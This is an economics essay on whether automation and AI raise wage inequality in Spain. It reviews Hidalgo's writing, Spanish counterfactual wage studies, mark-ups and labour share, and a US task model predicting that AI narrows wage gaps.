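The evidence that low-paid work grew is weaker than the evidence that middle-paid jobs were lost. One of the European studies that Gortazar reviews, covering 1993 to 2006, found that low-paid employment in Spain hardly grew. The loss of middle-paid jobs matters more for Hidalgo's argument. Even so, as Sebastian also cautions, polarization need not mean higher inequality.

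### Construction, tourism and temporary contracts

Spain's housing boom and bust could produce a similar pattern without any automation. Construction employed about 2.7 million people in 2007 and only about 1 million in 2013. Sebastian classifies the craft trades, which include bricklayers, as middle-paid work. Men in these trades went from 17.3% of all Spanish employment in 1994 to 10.2% in 2024, the largest fall for either sex in any occupational group. Some of them worked in factories, where automation is a plausible cause, but most of the bricklaying jobs were lost because building stopped, not because machines replaced the workers.

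The construction explanation fits the sharper losses of middle-wage jobs after 2008 much better than the decline between 1994 and 2004. Before 2008, construction was adding jobs for bricklayers and electricians, so it can't easily explain the earlier decline and may even have hidden part of it. When jobs don't return after a recession, economists sometimes take this as a sign of automation, since firms may use a downturn to replace routine workers for good. That test is unreliable in Spain because construction employment was still far below its 2007 level more than fifteen years later.

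Tourism can raise low-paid employment whether or not factories are automating, because hotels and restaurants hire more waiters and cleaners when more visitors come. Growth in low-paid services is therefore weak evidence that displaced routine workers have moved into lower-paid jobs. But if low-paid employment barely grew before the crisis, there was little growth to attribute to tourism.

Temporary contracts help explain how quickly Spain lost jobs, because employers can dismiss temporary workers cheaply or let their contracts expire. They don't explain why the losses were greatest in middle-paid occupations, unless temporary workers were concentrated there, as they were in construction. Temporary contracts may also have slowed automation, since a firm that can hire someone for a week has less reason to buy a machine. Gortazar notes that very short contracts became much more common in the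 recovery that began in 2013.

If automation was an important cause, the decline should be greatest in jobs with many routine tasks. Ferreiro-Seoane and colleagues tested this with a European database that scores the routine, creative and social task content of each occupation from 0 to 1. Their risk indicator is routine + (1 − creative) + (1 − social), so it ranges from 0 to 3 and is highest for routine jobs with few creative or social tasks. They found that polarization in Spain was associated with the automation of routine work.

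This supports Hidalgo's argument, but an indicator built from task scores shows only which jobs machines could threaten, not which firms bought machines. Routine factory work is also relatively easy to move abroad, and Spanish manufacturers faced growing competition from China and eastern Europe in the same years.

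## Artificial intelligence and inequality in Hidalgo's later writing, 2024 to 2026

Earlier automation mostly threatened routine work. In the February 2024 article on the risks of AI, Hidalgo warns that machines may now replace skilled workers too, yet still expects inequality to grow. These predictions conflict, since a machine that competes with well-paid people should narrow wage gaps. Hidalgo's other reason for expecting inequality, the market power of technology companies, avoids this conflict, but there is little evidence on it for Spain. Spanish wage data link automation to higher inequality up to 2019. The evidence for generative AI, which produces text and code, is much more limited, and one detailed American model predicts that it will make wages more equal.

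### AI and skilled workers

Hidalgo repeats the familiar account of routine work and adds that skilled pay kept rising in most developed economies while unskilled pay stagnated or fell. Spain fits this pattern poorly because its graduate pay premium fell for years. He then argues that education may no longer protect people, since AI can do things that seemed like science fiction a decade earlier.

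That prediction has held up well. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. None of this is routine work, so machines are no longer limited to routine tasks. But a job usually contains many tasks, and if an agent does some of them, a person may still have to do the rest.

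In *Percepción y disrupción*, an academic study of the Basque Country, Hidalgo Pérez (2024) also asks whether generative AI breaks with skill-biased technical change. The study combines a national survey with Basque household data and finds that exposure to AI varies by gender, education and industry. Exposure shows whose work AI could affect, but not whether their pay will rise or fall.

In the task model, if AI simply replaces skilled labour, the wage gap between high-skill and medium-skill workers narrows. Suppose medium-skill workers are twice as numerous as high-skill workers, and each group does 40% of all tasks. With equal spending on every task, a high-skill worker earns twice as much as a medium-skill one. If AI takes over a quarter of the high-skill tasks, that group is left with 30% of all tasks, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.5. Some high-skill workers then move into medium-skill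 tasks, which lowers pay there and restores part of the gap, but not all of it.

For wage inequality to rise anyway, AI would have to make the best-paid people more productive in the tasks they keep, or favour some skilled workers over others. Hidalgo doesn't say in his article which to expect. In *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, Cabrales (2026) expects AI to favour senior workers and make it harder for juniors to get hired. Two people with the same degree could then do very differently, depending on whether they graduated before or after employers began giving beginners' work to AI.

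### Market power, from 2018 to 2024

Hidalgo describes a second way inequality can grow, regardless of which workers AI replaces. If a few firms dominate their markets, they can charge more than their costs justify, and a larger share of income goes to their owners.

In a June 2018 essay in Letras Libres, Hidalgo explains why this might happen on digital platforms, which connect two groups such as passengers and drivers. Each new driver makes the platform more useful to passengers, and each new passenger makes it more useful to drivers, so a large platform tends to get larger. Serving one more customer costs the platform almost nothing, while new competitors may have to run at a loss for years in a market that another firm already dominates. Hidalgo also cites research on "superstar" firms by David Autor and colleagues, who suggest that better-informed customers have become more sensitive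 to price. This shifts sales to the firms with the lowest costs, including firms outside the internet sector such as Walmart.

Hidalgo concedes that big technology companies fit poorly with the usual case against monopolies, which is that they overcharge consumers and neglect innovation. Google gives many services away, Amazon has made shopping easier, and such companies spend heavily on research. He looks instead at the harm to people and businesses that sell through platforms. He cites an estimate that Amazon's margin on the fees it charges sellers could reach 20% of revenue. A dominant platform can also hold down pay, because drivers and couriers have few other places to work. Economists call a buyer with this power a monopsony.

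A standard formula shows how both kinds of power reduce labour's share of a firm's revenue:

labour share = α · d / μ

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour, μ is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and d is the wage as a fraction of what the last worker adds to revenue. In a perfectly competitive market, μ and d both equal 1, so if α is 0.66, workers receive 66% of revenue. Their share can fall even if no machine replaces a worker. It falls to 55% if the firm can charge 20% above the cost of producing one more unit, and to about 50% if the firm can also pay 10% less than the last worker adds to revenue.

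By 2024, Hidalgo had shifted focus from platform workers to how income is divided across the whole economy. Hidalgo cites economist Jan Eeckhout's book *The Profit Paradox* for the claim that growing market power has concentrated profits in the firms that create new technology. On this view, the pay of skilled workers explains only part of the rise in inequality. Hidalgo expects AI to raise corporate margins further and worries about the political power of the few companies that control it.

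Mark-ups, meaning prices relative to costs, are well documented to have risen at large listed companies. *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* cites an estimate by Jan De Loecker and Eeckhout of increases of 40% to 60%, depending on the continent. It is less clear why mark-ups rose. Companies may have become harder to compete with, or the most efficient ones may have grown and cut their costs by more than their prices. Breaking up a dominant firm makes more sense in the first case than in the second, where it could also raise costs.

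Hidalgo gives no figures for Spain in either piece. Whether higher profits increase inequality among Spaniards also depends on who owns the shares, which he does not address. Many shareholders of the big AI companies live outside Spain. If Spanish workers lose income to them, measured inequality within Spain might barely change, even though those workers would be poorer.

### What automation did to Spanish wages

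The most direct test for Spain is *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality*, in which Raquel Sebastian, Pedro Salas-Rojo, Juan César Palomino and Juan Gabriel Rodríguez estimate what Spanish wages would have been in 2019 if machines had not displaced workers from tasks after 2000.

They first sorted workers aged 25 to 65 into groups by age, sex, education and region, and measured how much each group's average wage had changed. Then they ran a regression, which in simplified form is

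Δ ln w_g = β · A_g + γ · X_g + e_g

where A_g is group g's exposure to automation and X_g stands for other influences, including trade, education, employment rates and mark-ups. The last term, e_g, is whatever the regression can't explain. Subtracting β · A_g from each group's log wage gives its counterfactual wage. If automation cut the pay of young, less educated men in Murcia by 10%, to €1,350 a month, for example, the calculation puts it back at €1,500. If older graduates in Madrid earned €3,000 and automation did not affect them, the ratio between the two groups drops from 2.2 to 2.

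The measure of automation is better than most. The four economists scored how routine each occupation is on a continuous scale, whereas a common older method counts the share of a group's workers in the most routine third of occupations and leaves out jobs just below the cutoff. They also allowed an occupation's score to change over time. A bank clerk who used to count cash and now advises customers, for example, has a less routine job under the same title. To avoid mistaking an effect of wages for a cause of them, they used a shift-share instrument, which typically predicts a group's exposure from its initial mix of jobs and broader trends in those jobs.

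They found that the Gini coefficient of wages in 2019 would have been about 21.5% lower without this displacement, so a value of 0.30 would have been about 0.24. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. The gap between high- and low-educated workers would have been about 43% smaller. Young people with little education lost the most, while older workers often lost nothing or gained.

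The paper also reports that the top tenth's share of wages would have been 3.9% smaller and the bottom tenth's 2.2% larger, with the middle half gaining only 0.15%. These figures are probably percentage points. If the top tenth earned a quarter of all wages, a relative cut of 3.9% would move only about 1% of total pay, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in the Gini. Either way, the middle half's share hardly changes, so most of the redistribution is between the top and the bottom. That is not really what Hidalgo's account of a squeezed middle would lead a reader to expect.

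This is the strongest Spanish evidence for Hidalgo's link between automation and inequality, but it does not mean that inequality rose by 21.5%. Other forces pushed wages closer together for part of the period, as the falling graduate premium shows. The estimate also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without automation, and it applies US occupation descriptions to Spanish jobs. Because it uses group averages, it can't properly capture wage differences among similar workers, which were central to Hidalgo's research on the United States.

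Mark-ups played only a secondary role in these results. This is evidence against market power as a major cause of wage inequality in Spain, but it does little to test Hidalgo's main claim, because a study of wages leaves out dividends and capital gains.

Hidalgo also draws too sharp a contrast between inequality and unemployment for Spain. The four economists cite data in which the Gini coefficient for incomes before taxes and benefits rose by 6.4 points between 2000 and 2016. Most of that rise, 4.7 points, came after 2008, when millions of Spaniards lost their jobs. Even if AI causes no permanent mass unemployment, a long period of job losses could raise inequality a great deal.

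### How inequality can rise while polarization fades

Spanish employment has recently stopped following the U-shaped pattern that Hidalgo describes. In an article for a journal of Funcas, the research foundation of Spain's savings banks, Sebastian finds that between 2014 and 2024 the losses were among the lowest-paid occupations and the growth among better-paid ones. Middle-paid occupations did not shrink much. Adding Sebastian's figures for men and women gives these shares of employment over the whole period.

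| Occupations | 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-paid | 33.1% | 33.6% |
| Middle-paid | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| High-paid | 25.9% | 36.8% |

Almost all of the employment share that middle-paid jobs lost went to high-paid jobs. Many of the new professionals were women, whose share of total employment grew considerably, and many were probably young graduates who had never done routine work. The shift therefore doesn't mean that former machine operators became engineers.

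A shift toward better jobs can lower or raise inequality, depending on what happens to pay. Suppose low, middle and high jobs pay €1,000, €1,500 and €2,500 a month and make up 34%, 30% and 36% of employment. The Gini is 0.203. If 6% of workers then move from low-paid to high-paid jobs and pay stays fixed, the Gini falls slightly, to 0.193. If pay in the high-paid jobs also rises to €2,800, the Gini rises to 0.219, even though the middle has kept its share of employment and the bottom has shrunk.

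Something like this may have happened in Spain. *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* separately estimates the effect of AI between 2015 and 2019, when employment was already shifting upward. Without AI, the 2019 Gini would have been 9.9% lower by one of the two measures of exposure. Automation tended to lower the pay of middle- and low-skilled workers, while AI tended to raise pay at the top.

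That is a surprisingly large effect for four years when AI was still fairly new to most workplaces. The measure scores occupations by how far AI relates to their tasks, whether or not employers had bought any AI, so the effect could partly reflect other reasons professionals did well in the recovery. The measure also covers technologies that predate ChatGPT, such as image recognition. An AI that helps an engineer analyse data may raise the engineer's pay, but an agent that can do the whole analysis may not.

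### A model in which AI reduces inequality

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) predict that generative AI will substantially reduce wage inequality in the United States. In their model, average wages rise by 24%, wages in the bottom half of the distribution rise by more than 40%, and wages at the top hardly change.

Workers in the model have five kinds of skill (manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal), learn on the job and choose their occupations with future pay in mind. The output of someone who spends time ℓ on a task is

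y = ℓ · γ · f(h, r)

where h is the worker's skills, r is the skills that the task requires, and f measures how well the two match. AI can raise γ, which makes everyone more productive at the task, or it can do the task without a person. These are the usual effects in task models. Althoff and Reichardt add simplification, in which AI lowers r, so that people with less skill can do the task well.

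An expert might write six good reports a week and a novice two. If AI raises everyone's output by half, they write nine and three, and the expert is still three times as productive. If AI instead makes the writing itself easier, the expert might write seven and the novice five. The expert is then only 1.4 times as productive, and employers have much less reason to pay for expertise.

Simplification accounts for the entire fall in inequality in the model. It also lowers the wages of architects, engineers and executives. Occupations whose wages fall typically employ more people, because many more workers can now do these jobs. Cabrales similarly argues that automation in general can lower the expertise a job needs, which lets more people compete for it.

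The prediction therefore depends on how much AI really simplifies work, which Althoff and Reichardt did not observe directly. They had language models rate a very large number of tasks, using questions close to those in surveys of human experts, and checked the ratings against expert judgments and experiments. Those checks make the ratings more credible, but a rating from 2025 may already be out of date. Simplifying a task, such as writing a report, also helps a novice only if the employer still needs a person to do it, and not if an AI agent can do it alone.

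Early data modestly support the model's predictions. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the occupations that should benefit according to the model began to receive a larger share of total wages, and by mid-2025 about 8% of the predicted long-run effect had appeared. However, these data only test which occupations grow, not whether wages become more equal.

Althoff and Reichardt also assume that employers compete for workers and pay them the full value of what they add, which rules out the market power in Hidalgo's argument. Wages could become more equal, as Althoff and Reichardt predict, while a growing share of income goes to shareholders, as Hidalgo fears.

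### Policy and the 2026 interview

The policies in Hidalgo's 2024 article mostly address the labour market. Hidalgo wants governments to monitor the pace of automation, help displaced workers change jobs, and promote education and retraining. Hidalgo also calls for research into uses of AI that support human creativity and collaboration, especially in low- and medium-skill jobs. This last proposal fits well with Althoff and Reichardt's results, since wage gaps narrow in their model because tools help less skilled workers do harder tasks.

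Retraining is harder to plan than it was when machines did only routine work. A bookkeeper could once train for analytical work with some confidence that computers would not take that over too. Retraining also wouldn't do much about high corporate margins. The article calls for regulation of AI and transparent governance. It attributes part of the problem to concentrated profits but doesn't propose competition policy or taxes on profits. The 2018 essay was more specific and called for a new approach to antitrust that counts the costs to society as well as to consumers.

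Hidalgo's view had changed little by November 2026, judging from the Alternativas económicas interview *El problema es qué tipo de trabajo habrá y en qué condiciones*. They use AI every day to write reports and prepare classes, and still expect there to be work. Asked why anyone will need people, Hidalgo returns to the distinction they drew in 2019 between machines that do some of a job's tasks and machines that do practically all of them. Their example is a journalist, who interviews, phones, searches and writes, and still has to combine the results into a finished product. Funcas (2026) likewise argues that the central question is now how AI changes the composition of employment rather than whether it will destroy jobs on a massive scale.

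Hidalgo now puts more emphasis on the quality of work. According to the magazine's introduction to the interview, he thinks some people may end up in worse-paid occupations and that young people in particular may lose opportunities to learn. Retraining courses are a poor substitute for those opportunities. A junior lawyer, for example, learns partly by drafting routine documents that a senior lawyer then corrects. If AI drafts them more cheaply, the firm saves money on each document but trains fewer people who can later judge whether the AI's drafts are correct.
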